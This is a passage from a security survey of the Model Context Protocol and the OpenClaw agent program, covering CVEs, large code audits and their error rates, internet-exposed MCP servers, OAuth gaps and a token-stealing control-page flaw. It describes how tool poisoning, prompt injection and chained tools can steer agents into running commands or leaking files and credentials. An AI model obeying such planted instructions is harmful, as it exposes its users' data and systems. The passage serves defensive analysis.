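A major revision of the standard followed on 28 July 2026. According to Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, its main changes concern web connections, authorization and user interfaces, none of which alters how a local server starts. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, argues that the revision moves even more enforcement from the protocol to developers. The Model Context Protocol project's page for its security group, however, lists the isolation of STDIO processes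 as a subject for the group that works on connections.

### Browser protection, the Inspector and a starter template

The maintainers did treat another default as a vulnerability. A hostile web page can sometimes trick the browser into treating a local web server as part of the attacker's own site, which lets the page send requests to that server. A server can defend against this by checking which address each request names. The TypeScript kit included this check but left it off by default, so it protected only developers who knew to turn it on.

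This flaw, CVE-2025-66414, affected servers that ran without a login, which the standard permits. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.24.0 in December 2025. Servers built with the kit's ready-made web setup now have the check on by default when they listen only on the local machine, but developers who assemble their own web setup still have to add it. The maintainers could change this default with little disruption because hardly any legitimate local server needs requests from unknown websites, whereas using a STDIO server always involves starting a program.

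The MCP Inspector, Anthropic's official tool for testing servers, consists of a web page and a helper program on the developer's computer that starts the server under test. Before version 0.14.1, the helper accepted requests without any login, so a hostile website open in the developer's browser could send it a request to start a program (CVE-2025-49596). The June 2025 fix requires a secret token for each session and checks where requests come from. The helper still starts programs the same way, but the fix restricts who can request this, as Anthropic expects other developers to do in their own wrappers.

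OX also attributes CVE-2025-54994 to the STDIO launch, but that flaw arises after the server has launched. It was in create-mcp-server-stdio, an independent developer's starter template for MCP servers. One of the sample tools passed its input to the shell without sanitizing it, so text from the model could run as a command. The developer fixed the template in version 0.0.13, and the advisory appeared in September 2025.

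The advisory lists the template package as the affected product but does not identify any project generated from it, so it does not establish that the flaw spread. It probably did, because developers use a starter template to copy its code. A project that included the flawed tool would keep it until its developer removed it, and a scanner that checks the project's dependencies for the template could miss the copied code.

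## Large code audits of MCP servers and how many findings were real

The SQLite server and the LiteLLM gateway are single cases, so they show little about how many MCP servers have similar flaws. To measure that, researchers download the source code of hundreds or thousands of servers, run scanners over it and, in the better studies, check some of the results by hand. Their headline rates range from under 1% to almost 97% of servers.

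Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, ran a scanner called SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools in total. They had collected the servers from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025. The scanner uses a language model to find the code behind each tool, then looks for paths by which outside text could reach a risky operation, such as opening a file or running a command. Fixed rules discard implausible paths. For each remaining path, the model drafts a test and predicts what a successful attack would do. The scanner counts each path with such a draft as a finding, and it reported 27,123 findings.

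The researchers then drew a random sample of 100 servers and tested all 150 findings from those servers on an isolated machine. The predicted effect occurred in 124 cases (83%). Some of the other 26 may also be real, because the analysts could not always supply the accounts or storage services that a test needed.

Zha and colleagues warn against treating the total number of findings as a measure of how common vulnerabilities are. The sample does not match the whole collection well enough to support an estimate of about 22,000 flaws, or 83% of the 27,123 findings. It produced 1.5 findings per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and provides little information about the largest servers. Nobody has established how many separate defects the 27,123 findings represent.

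"Confirmed" here also means only that the predicted effect occurred, not that the effect was a flaw. For example, the team counts a terminal server's ability to run any command as a vulnerability, although the server's purpose is to run commands and its developer might consider this ability intended. The sampled servers averaged more than one confirmed finding each, far more than in the other large audits that tested their results, and this broad definition is probably a large part of the reason.

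SCAN-MCP also misses flaws. When the researchers switched off its evidence filters, reports rose from 150 to 519 and confirmed findings from 124 to 168, so the filters had removed 44 real findings along with 325 unconfirmed ones. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, was much less accurate on the same servers, where only 70 of its 191 reports were confirmed, but SCAN-MCP had missed 43 of those 70.

### Tools that are unsafe only together

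About 31% of the reported findings involve two or more tools on the same server. For example, one tool might save information and another might act on it after checking that the request looks safe. Each tool may pass a security review on its own. But if the second tool checks only the request, and the first can change what the request refers to, an unsafe action can pass the check.

Ordinary code scanners have trouble detecting that one tool can affect another when neither calls the other, because they follow calls between functions. The model or the user decides at run time to use one tool and then the other, so the connection doesn't appear in the source code. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, SCAN-MCP asks a model whether the first could affect the second.

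The sample contained 20 findings of this kind, and analysts confirmed 19 of them, on nine servers. When they tried the last tool in each of those 19 sequences alone, the effect never occurred. This is good evidence that the combination mattered, though nine servers are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The scanner also considers only tools on the same server, but a user who connects several servers to one agent can create combinations that no maintainer has seen.

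### Trend Micro's 4.1%

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a scan of about 19,000 open-source MCP repositories using an agent built on Google's Gemini model. The agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. The researchers looked at a few and found that the model was reporting every potential issue, although they had told it not to. They then gave the same model a stricter prompt and asked it to remove the mistaken reports, which left just over 15,000.

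They drew a random sample of 2,287 from these and passed it to a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which flagged 438 as real. People then reviewed all 438 and confirmed 93.

More than half of the 438 failed because the agent had ignored the surrounding code. It sometimes reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database when the server already let its users change that database. Other reports concerned local STDIO servers, where an attacker able to exploit the flaw would already have more serious access. Oliveira and Fiser concede that some of the rejected findings might still be exploitable in unusual circumstances, so a different reviewer could have accepted more than 93.

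People reviewed 438 flags and found that 93 (21.2%) were real. The 4.1% in the article's summary is those 93 divided by the sample of 2,287 flags that survived the second pass, so it is not a share of servers.

The article later multiplies 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to estimate that about 770 vulnerabilities exist, but 4.1% is a share of flags, not repositories. Multiplying it by the 15,000 flags from which the sample came gives a little over 600 vulnerabilities. The error is small only because the numbers of flags and repositories happen to be close. The number of affected repositories would be lower than the number of vulnerabilities, because one repository can have several flaws (the 93 appear to come from 68 repositories).

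Both estimates leave out flaws that the agents missed. Nobody reviewed the 1,849 sampled flags that the Claude agent discarded. Trend Micro allows for this by assuming that the agent kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws, which is the main reason the top of its published range of 600 to 1,650 is so high. That assumption is not based on any measurement, and the range still excludes flaws that the first Gemini pass did not flag.

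### AI-written code and popular projects

Oliveira and Fiser also asked whether servers with AI-written code are more often vulnerable, and their two measures gave opposite results. For the first, they looked for AI bots among each repository's recorded contributors. Bots were active in 8.3% of all repositories but in only 3% of those with confirmed flaws. That 3% is two repositories out of 68, and in one of them bots accounted for five of almost 14,000 recorded events.

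The second measure is based on features that the researchers associate with AI-written code, such as emoji, decorative boxes and excessive error handling. By this measure, 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories showed signs of AI generation, compared with an estimate of "at least 20%" for all repositories. Trend Micro emphasizes this comparison in its summary.

The second measure catches developers who use AI but submit the code under their own names. The comparison is loose, though, because the 20% is a deliberately cautious estimate drawn from several indicators, and the article does not state which rule produced the 42.6%. The rule matters because one of the indicators, unused imports, appears in half of all repositories. Size could also explain the difference, since a larger repository is more likely to contain both a flaw and an emoji. Neither measure shows that AI assistance caused the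 flaws. Testing that would at least require comparing servers of similar size and purpose.

A follow-up, TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, matched the sweep's results with directory listings for 9,695 servers. The average number of issues per server varied little with GitHub stars. It was also similar for servers with and without a directory's verification badge, and for projects with few or many recorded changes, but repositories with no recorded changes of their own had the highest average. According to TrendAI, these are mostly mirrors and forks, which inherit their flaws from the original.

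This is a reasonable warning against choosing a server by its stars, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The follow-up counts 2,259 servers, or 23%, as having "confirmed security issues", although people had confirmed only 93 vulnerabilities in the original sweep. If most of the remaining issues are false alarms, the flat averages may mainly reflect scanner errors spread evenly across projects, and could hide a real difference between popular and obscure ones. Of the follow-up's 4,982 issues, 2,054 are missing logins, which the original sweep did not treat as vulnerabilities. Even a reliable correlation would not establish the causes, because popular projects attract more reviewers but also tend to have more features that can go wrong.

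### Why the headline rates differ

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers and prepared more than 37,000 of them to be run and tested. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, the highest rate among these audits. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were true. Different scanners also often disagreed.

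The manual check does not show that half of the flagged servers are safe, because it examined individual alerts, while the 96.89% is a share of servers, and one true alert is enough to make a server risky. If a server had five alerts, each with an independent 40% chance of being true, the chance of at least one real problem would be 92%. In practice the errors are not independent, because a bad rule repeatedly produces the same kind of false alert.

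In a small test for the website AppSec Santa, *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran a scanner from the networking company Cisco on 33 local servers with 433 tools. The scanner compared the tools' descriptions with a list of suspicious phrases and did not examine the tools' code. Cankurt judged six of its 27 detections to be genuine concerns. Ordinary instructions telling the model which tool to use first triggered all eight prompt injection warnings. Another warning came from a tool description that mentions web scripts to explain that the tool removes them.

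Even the six findings are uncertain, because only one person judged them and the article elsewhere calls one a false positive. Several concern powerful functions that the tool is meant to have, such as searching a user's files. The test is too small to give an error rate for scanners in general, but it shows where the errors come from.

Missing logins account for much of the disagreement between larger audits. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) examined 222 Python servers with more than 100 GitHub stars each and found at least one weakness in 191 (86.0%). Just over half of its 15,962 findings concern missing or faulty checks on who may use a server. This can be a serious problem for a server on a company's network, but it matters much less for a local STDIO server, which other machines cannot reach. Oliveira and Fiser told their agent to ignore missing logins because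 most MCP servers are known to lack them, but it failed to do so in 17% of cases.

Kumar and colleagues also do not describe checking their findings manually. They used a language model to draft 54 of the search rules and refined them until they ran without errors. A rule can run without errors and still flag code that is not vulnerable, so the 86.0% is best understood as the share of popular Python servers that deserve a closer look.

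The number of findings also depends on what a scanner is asked to look for. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, first asked its AI code analyser to report any vulnerability in a large set of MCP repositories, but stopped after a few hundred because there were too many results to handle. It then asked only for signs of deliberate harm, and the analyser marked 1,408 repositories as likely malicious. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the security and maintainability of MCP servers more broadly, but the rate Cankurt quotes from it, 5.5% of 1,899 servers, covers only tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description), so like VirusTotal's count, it doesn't measure how common careless code is.

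This also affects how to judge the Cisco scanner, which did badly in two other tests. In the one by Zha and colleagues, it produced two reports on 100 servers, and both were wrong. But in the mode tested, the scanner checks whether a tool's code does what its description promises. That check might expose a dishonest tool, but it would usually pass an honest one with a bug.

Some studies avoid the problem by counting only flaws they have shown to be exploitable. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about one for every 376 repositories. Of these, 67 had received CVE numbers by the time the paper was written. The rate is a minimum because the system looked for only three types of flaw and excluded tools that are meant to run commands. Padilla found 68 flaws in 414 servers by testing live servers on the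 internet, so that rate does not apply to downloaded source code.

Sun and colleagues also tested two existing scanners on 130 servers that experts had judged clean and 130 with known flaws. One scanner wrongly flagged 43.1% of the clean servers and missed 63.8% of the flawed ones. The other wrongly flagged 24.6% and missed 73.1%. The team's own system had found more than half of the flawed servers, so the comparison favours that system. Even so, both scanners raised many false alarms while missing most of the flawed servers, so a reported rate of flawed servers can't be corrected just by subtracting false alarms.

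| Audit | What it covered | Headline result | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | 27,123 reported findings | Analysts reproduced 124 of 150 |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | 17,558 flags | Reviewers confirmed 93 from a sample of 2,287 |
| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 servers collected | 96.89% rated risky by scanners | Under half of sampled alerts were true |
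| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | 86.0% with a weakness | None described |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | 106 vulnerabilities | The system reproduced all 106 |
| Cankurt | 33 local servers | 27 detections | One reviewer judged 6 genuine |

The collections include projects that are not MCP servers and projects that few people are likely to use. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) reports a manual check of 170 repositories that software had sorted by whether they implement MCP. It found that 83.0% were genuine, and the false matches included projects for the game Minecraft that use the same initials. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that more than half of the projects it examined in six marketplaces were abandoned or of little value. None of the rates above accounts for how many people use each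 server, so a flaw in one of these projects, which may affect nobody, counts the same as a flaw in a popular server that affects thousands of people.

### The most common types of flaw

Two studies start from previously reported vulnerabilities. He and colleagues selected their 24 cases from 119 CVE records. Most of the rejected records were unrelated to the Model Context Protocol, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, medicine and industrial control. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, 35 from the US government's vulnerability database and 18 from the public issue trackers of popular servers.

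The most common flaw in both collections lets outside text run as a command or program code. The second most common is path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the folder it should stay in. The table compares the two collections with the 93 flaws that Trend Micro confirmed.

| Type of flaw | Oliveira and Fiser (93) | He and colleagues (24) | Shi and colleagues (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
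| Running commands or code | 22.5% | 46% | 55% |
| Path traversal | 19% | 21% | 17% |
| SQL injection | 26% | None listed | 4% |
| Unauthorized access or login bypass | 7.5% | 8% | 11% |

Path traversal makes up a similar share of all three, but SQL injection is the largest group in Trend Micro's sample and almost absent from the public records. One likely reason is that researchers look for and report flaws that give an attacker control of a whole machine. The same selection may help explain why 21 of the 24 cases that He and colleagues collected are rated critical or high severity. Public records are a poor guide to how often each mistake occurs in ordinary code.

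The two collections are also small and overlap. Both teams searched for "MCP" in largely the same records, up to February 2026. Shi and colleagues counted 35 vulnerabilities in open-source servers, while He and colleagues counted 11 in servers, eight in client applications and five in development kits. Deciding which records are about MCP servers evidently takes considerable judgment.

The causes are less disputed. He et al. attribute 18 of their 24 cases to code that passes input on without checking it properly, and Shi et al. find the same broad pattern in 43 of their 53 cases. Like the flaw in the SQLite server, these are old mistakes with well-known fixes, but MCP adds a new way to trigger them because a model now fills in the inputs.

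### How maintainers responded

Maintainers acted on most of the reports in the study of 53 vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues classified 33 responses as high-priority repairs and eight as low-priority ones. In nine cases the maintainers replied but did not fix the problem, and in three they never answered.

On average, the 41 repairs took 37.3 days and changed about 204 lines of code across three files. Maintainers rewrote the risky part in a safer way in 19 cases and added input checks in 17. They removed the feature altogether in three cases and isolated it from the rest of the system in two.

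Four of the repairs did not work and another 12 vulnerabilities were not repaired, leaving 16 of the 53 (30%) still exploitable. In one case, the developer of Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text, added a filter to stop it from fetching pages on private networks. A user then pointed out that the filter was minimal and had the same gaps as the project it came from.

The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended, and they may have stayed open much longer. The response rate is probably higher than the wider community's, because someone had found and written up these vulnerabilities, many of them in well-known projects, and abandoned servers seldom get that much attention.

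Maintainers do not always agree that a report describes a vulnerability. Zha and colleagues told the maker of a widely used browser-automation server that a combination of its tools could send private files to a hostile website. The maker replied that this was outside the project's security scope, but changed how the server handles file uploads about two weeks later. A record of formal responses would count that report as rejected even though users got a fix.

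Because code repairs are slow, Shi and colleagues tested a stopgap that doesn't change the server's code. They added security warnings to the tools' descriptions and had the model reconsider each call before making it. Attacks succeeded in 506 of 792 test cases without these measures and in only one with both. They tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The method also protects only against attacks that go through the model, so anyone who can reach the server directly can still exploit the flaw.

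## MCP servers left open to the internet

Strangers cannot reach a local server on a STDIO connection, but its developer may later want to use it from a phone or share it with a colleague. The developer then switches the server to a web connection and uploads it to a cheap hosting platform, where it works immediately at a public address, even if it has no login.

Some MCP servers running on personal computers can be reached from the internet. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes one that apparently ran on a personal laptop and offered tools for running shell commands and reading the clipboard. Censys only read the list of tools, so it does not know whether they worked.

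An open server may also give strangers access to other systems. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* explains that some servers require no credentials from callers but use their owner's stored credentials to log in to another system. Anyone who calls such a server can act with the owner's permissions without seeing those credentials.

### What the specification requires

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, did not require remote servers to have a login. The March 2025 revision added rules based on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access. With OAuth, users log in at the service that holds their account and approve the application's request. The service then gives the application a token that allows certain actions, so the application never handles the password.

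Authorization is optional in the March 2025 revision of the MCP specification, although *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory from that date. It is also optional in every later revision, including the current one of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026), and in the draft of the next. For web-based servers that support authorization, following the OAuth rules is a recommendation ("should"), not a requirement.

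The specification's page on web connections, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, goes a little further, recommending authentication for all connections and that servers running locally accept connections only from the same machine. Its one firm requirement here is that servers check which website a request comes from. That check stops a hostile web page in the user's browser, but not a stranger who connects with their own program.

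Revisions to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification have mostly tightened the rules for servers that use OAuth. Since June 2025, these servers have had to check that each token was meant for them. According to the protocol's list of changes for July 2026, applications must also tie saved credentials to the login service that issued them. The specification recommends that web servers have a login but does not require it.

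Padilla proposes reversing the default, so that development kits turn OAuth on for web connections and developers have to turn it off deliberately. The precedent is Elasticsearch and Redis, databases that once accepted network connections without a login by default. Operators of intentionally public servers would have to change one extra setting.

### Padilla's scans in July 2026

Padilla collected possible server addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs, GitHub, package registries, MCP directories and search engines for internet-connected machines. A program then sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and recorded a server as confirmed if the reply was correct. Four runs between 15 and 24 July confirmed 640 distinct servers.

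Padilla then tested 414 of them with a program that reads a server's tool list and calls its tools with inputs designed to reveal flaws. The other 226 rejected the tests, gave malformed replies or had gone offline. The program flagged possible command injection on 38 servers and possible tool poisoning on 47, but Padilla treats these counts as estimates. Manual checks produced the 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of these, 49 were still under embargo when the paper appeared, with a batch due for release in October.

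Some of the vulnerabilities are more firmly confirmed than others. One server, which searches a collection of documents, returned far more data than usual when Padilla tested it for SQL injection, and its maintainer released a fix. Another fetched any web address that a caller supplied. When Padilla gave it an internal address from which cloud servers can obtain credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't prove, as Padilla claims, that the server could reach the address, because a failed connection can also take a long time. The maintainer has since limited the tool to approved sites.

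### The 91.8% without OAuth

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. The rate among all MCP servers is almost certainly lower, because Padilla confirmed a server only if it answered the opening message without a login, which excluded servers that require credentials from the start.

The paper also sometimes calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", which is a different claim. In the 21 July run, Padilla recorded that 106 of 464 servers let anyone call a tool without any credential. The paper's ethics section says that none of the tested servers required authentication. That cannot be true of the 34 that used OAuth, unless the statement refers only to the opening message.

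Zhou and colleagues used a broader sample that included servers requiring a login. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from the search engines Shodan and FOFA and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. They checked 100 by hand and found one mistake.

| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credential of any kind | 40.5% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

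Padilla's rate is higher on the first measure and lower on the second, so sampling alone does not explain the difference. The two studies also seem to have used different tests for an open server. Zhou and colleagues counted servers that exposed their tools without authentication, while Padilla's 106 are servers that accept a tool call. A server that shows its tool list to anyone but requires a key to run a tool could count as open in Zhou's study and closed in Padilla's.

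### How quickly servers disappear

The 21 July run confirmed 464 servers. Three days later, 271 of them still answered and 193 (41.6%) did not. The later run also found 25 servers that the earlier one had not, for a total of 296. If servers kept disappearing at that rate, half would be gone in less than four days.

Some of the 193 servers that disappeared had probably not gone for good. In a stable population, about as many servers should appear as disappear, but only 25 new ones appeared, even though Padilla had more addresses to try. Either the method is slow to find new servers or the last run missed some that still existed. Padilla mentions laptops that lose their connection and hosting platforms that restart projects. Some platforms also create temporary preview copies of a project, and each copy can look like a short-lived server.

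The totals for all four runs suggest that much of the turnover is real, though. The last two runs found 489 of the 640 servers, so 151 appeared only in the first two. The first two runs confirmed at most 212 distinct servers, so at least 71% of those were missing from both later runs. A brief outage is less likely to explain why a server was missing from two scans three days apart, although changes to the scanner could have contributed.

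Short-lived servers give attackers less time, but their owners are harder to warn because a server may be gone before the warning arrives. The same flawed code may also return at a new address. The most dangerous servers seem to last longer. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, nine (22%) had disappeared three days later, about half the rate for the other servers. Padilla describes those nine as repaired or shut down in one passage of the paper, but acknowledges in another that a server's disappearance does not prove a repair.

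### Why the counts differ

Censys began scanning for MCP servers on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services four days later and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of that increase probably came from the new scanner covering more of the internet. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorization. OX Security started from marketplace listings instead and reached a total of 15,465, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some were on expired domains or home-style connections that forward traffic to a private machine.

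| Date | What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Servers with no authorization | About 1,000 | SiliconANGLE |
| 28 April 2026 | Services that answered as MCP servers | 12,520 | Censys |
| 6 May 2026 | The same, after eight more days | Over 21,000 | Censys |
| May 2026 (published) | Live servers found through two search engines | 7,973 | Zhou and colleagues |
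| July 2026 | Servers that answered in at least one of four runs | 640 | Padilla |
| October 2026 (published) | Servers listed in marketplaces | 15,465 | The Hacker News |

A large count of exposed services may include many copies of the same one. In Censys's April data, 42.6% of services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service. One group consisted of 319 regional versions of what looked like a local-government project, and a single network address hosted 177 services. Censys also found 18 machines running the same supposed company server with fake access keys, probably as a decoy.

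None of these searches covers every MCP server. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that search engines can miss servers behind firewalls or large content-delivery networks, and private company servers are invisible from outside. Searches may also be more likely to find servers that respond to unknown clients. Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, reports that a team at the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without a login, which may partly reflect how the team found them.

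Padilla reports 687 tools, across 640 servers, that can run shell commands without a login. Censys reports that 687 of its 12,520 services have some form of system control. Padilla counts tools and Censys counts services, in different populations, so the match is either a coincidence or an error. Censys also gives a narrower count of roughly 90 servers whose tools have names that plainly refer to running commands.

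Future counts may be hard to compare with these. Padilla used the opening handshake to recognise servers, as did Zhou and colleagues, but the July 2026 MCP revision removes it, according to Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*. A scanner that still relies on the handshake could report a fall in numbers because it misses updated servers.

### Whether a server without OAuth is insecure

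OAuth is most useful when a service has many users with separate accounts. A developer who is a server's only user can keep strangers out with an API key, a long secret string that the application sends with each request. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of servers relied on such fixed keys or tokens. These protect a server only if they are hard to guess, and Padilla found some that were predictable or empty.

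Other servers need no login because they offer only public information. Censys counted 388 services for news and 411 for financial markets, and describes the financial services as mostly read-only. Most of the servers without authentication that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data.

One server in that selection was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many servers they examined, so this case is no basis for estimating how many of the 3,233 open servers hold private data.

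An intentionally public server can still have a serious flaw. An owner might reasonably open a document search to everyone, but the one Padilla tested was vulnerable to SQL injection. Requiring a login would have let fewer people exploit the flaw but would not have fixed it.

Servers that use OAuth can also be vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues tested the login process on 119 such servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. On 114 of them, anyone could register an application and choose where the login service sends its confirmation codes. An attacker who persuaded a user to approve a misleading request could then receive the code and take over the user's session. The current specification discourages this automatic registration but still allows it for older systems.

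The 119 servers are not a fair sample of servers that use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,118 that advertised automatic registration and had to drop 316 because of strict company access controls. This excluded many of the servers that were probably best protected.

There is less evidence of attacks on open servers than of exposure. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up several decoy MCP servers, one with no login. It saw no attacks aimed specifically at MCP, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). Attackers' interest may have grown since then. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, has described a probe that searches for MCP servers and exposed agent settings.

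### Testing other people's servers

Researchers cannot learn how many open servers let strangers read private data or change something without calling the servers' tools. The servers' owners have not agreed to such tests, and a public address does not imply permission to try every tool.

Censys was the most cautious, reading the tool lists without running any of the tools. Zhou and colleagues tested logins with their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They apparently went further with the customer database, since a tool list would not normally show how many records the database held. They reported the flaws they confirmed and obtained nine CVEs, although Padilla wrongly writes that they disclosed none.

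Padilla's tests were the most intrusive. To limit the risk, Padilla opened no more than three connections at once to each shared hosting platform and ran no tests meant to overload a server. Padilla also reports keeping no data from the servers and using only harmless test commands.

Even with these precautions, the main problem is that an outsider cannot be sure what a tool will do. An innocent-looking call might send an email or place an order. The SQL injection test also made a stranger's server send extra records, though Padilla did not read or keep them.

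When a project offered no private channel for reporting flaws, Padilla used its public issue tracker, where even a vague notice can draw attackers to a server that is still running. Some maintainers fixed their software within a day, while others did not respond for weeks or had abandoned projects that were still online.

The best argument for testing live servers is that source code does not show how an owner has configured them. This justifies checking whether a server requires a login, which usually takes only a request for the tool list. It is a weaker reason to test how a live server's tools handle hostile input, because when the code is public, researchers can install their own copy and test that, as Zha and colleagues did in their audit.

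## OpenClaw: an agent program that spread faster than its safeguards

An attacker who takes over a complete agent program can use everything its owner connected to it, not just the tools on a single open MCP server. OpenClaw, the best-documented program of this kind, gained its first large group of users in the same few weeks that its security problems appeared.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates its first release to November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. The name was a pun on Claude, and Anthropic raised trademark concerns. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw by the end of that week.

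Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) report in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that OpenClaw collected over 250,000 stars on GitHub within four months of its launch, more than any other project there. A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so it measures attention better than use. Censys saw the number of publicly reachable copies of OpenClaw rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week.

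In January 2026, OpenClaw's security policy listed one person's Gmail address for vulnerability reports. Under a later version, people report each flaw to the repository that contains it. An "openclaw" organisation on GitHub now holds those repositories, including separate ones for the program, the ClawHub marketplace and the threat model.

OpenClaw's central program, called the gateway, receives messages from chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, passes them to the agent and sends back the replies. Anyone who controls the gateway also controls the agent. The owner can manage the gateway through a control page in a web browser.

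### The defaults in January 2026

OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a documentation page from 25 January, describes the default settings just before the program's rapid spread. The gateway listened only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach.

The gateway required a token or password only if the owner had set one. Without one, any program on the same computer could connect and change the agent's settings. The setup wizard had begun to create a token automatically, but an owner who skipped the wizard or deleted the setting still had no token.

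Chat messages had a stricter default. The agent sent unknown senders a short pairing code and ignored their messages until the owner approved the code. This gave little protection against requests from trusted people. The developers recall that on the first day, a friendly tester in a group chat asked the agent to list the contents of the home directory, and it posted the entire folder structure to the group.

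OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (12 January 2026) explains that owners could choose to run tools inside containers, which would limit the damage "when the model does something dumb". Otherwise, tools ran directly on the computer.

OpenClaw kept API keys, login tokens for online services and transcripts of past sessions, which could contain pasted passwords, in ordinary files in one folder. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* criticises the program for storing every key in a single plain-text file that every skill can read. The documentation lists several files, but this makes little practical difference because a skill has the agent's own access to all of them. Malicious skills on ClawHub searched for these credentials.

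The developers' January page calls running an agent with shell access "spicy" and warns that no setup is perfectly secure. It also gives a command that checks an installation for common mistakes. But users had to know about the command and run it, and many of the people installing OpenClaw that week had never administered a server.

### Did it listen to everyone by default?

Many reports describe the network setting differently. In a 9 February summary of research by the security company SecurityScorecard, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces "out of the box", which makes it reachable from the internet unless something blocks the connection. OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist*, an anonymous guide, repeats the claim.

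This is probably wrong for an ordinary installation. The January documentation gives loopback as the default, as does a project change to OpenClaw's *docs* that warns against putting the web interface on the public internet. Censys, which had no reason to defend the project, also describes the default as local. *Network Security*, an unofficial walkthrough of the code, describes listening on all interfaces as an "extreme fallback" for when loopback is unavailable, but adds that the program stops with an error if the loopback setting produces any other address.

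Containers are the exception. OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a documentation page from October 2026, explains that the gateway listens on all interfaces when it detects that it is running in a container and the owner has not chosen a setting. Otherwise, connections forwarded from outside the container could not reach it. If the container images already worked this way in January, both accounts could be right about different installations, but the January documentation does not show whether they did.

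Owners also had good reasons to change the default. Many ran OpenClaw on a rented server and wanted to reach it from home. According to documentation from Kunpeng, Huawei's server platform, chat services such as WhatsApp and WeChat typically have to push messages to the server, so closing the server to the internet disables those chat features.

Some published instructions made it easy to switch the OpenClaw gateway from listening on loopback to listening on all interfaces. *Enabling Global Bind for OpenClaw Gateway*, an AI-generated guide from lzwjava, provides sample settings for the change. They require a token but include a complete one, so a reader who pasted the whole block would be protecting the gateway with a secret that anyone can look up. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, from AI Insight Log, describes listening on all interfaces as a common misconfiguration, though it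 is a weak source.

A gateway on the loopback address can also become reachable through a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside connections and forwards them to another program on the same machine. The forwarded requests then seem to be local. According to an advisory listed by GitLab, OpenClaw treated such requests as local in one of its chat connections, so requests from outside could skip the password. The project fixed this in version 2026.2.12. Before then, an owner using that chat connection behind a reverse proxy could be exposed even if the address setting was correct.

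An ordinary installation was therefore local by default, and most exposed copies probably became exposed through containers, proxies or deliberate changes. How many came from each is unknown, because an outside scan can show that a gateway is open but not how it was opened.

### CVE-2026-25253

The most serious early flaw was present regardless of the network setting. OpenClaw's control page runs in the owner's browser and uses a stored token to connect to the gateway. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page accepted a gateway address from a web link without checking it, and connected to that address as soon as it loaded. A malicious link could therefore make the owner's browser send the token to an attacker.

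The attacker could then use the token to connect to the real gateway, loosen its safety settings and run commands. Listening only on loopback didn't prevent this, because the connection started in the owner's browser. Requiring a token didn't prevent it either, because the attack stole the token.

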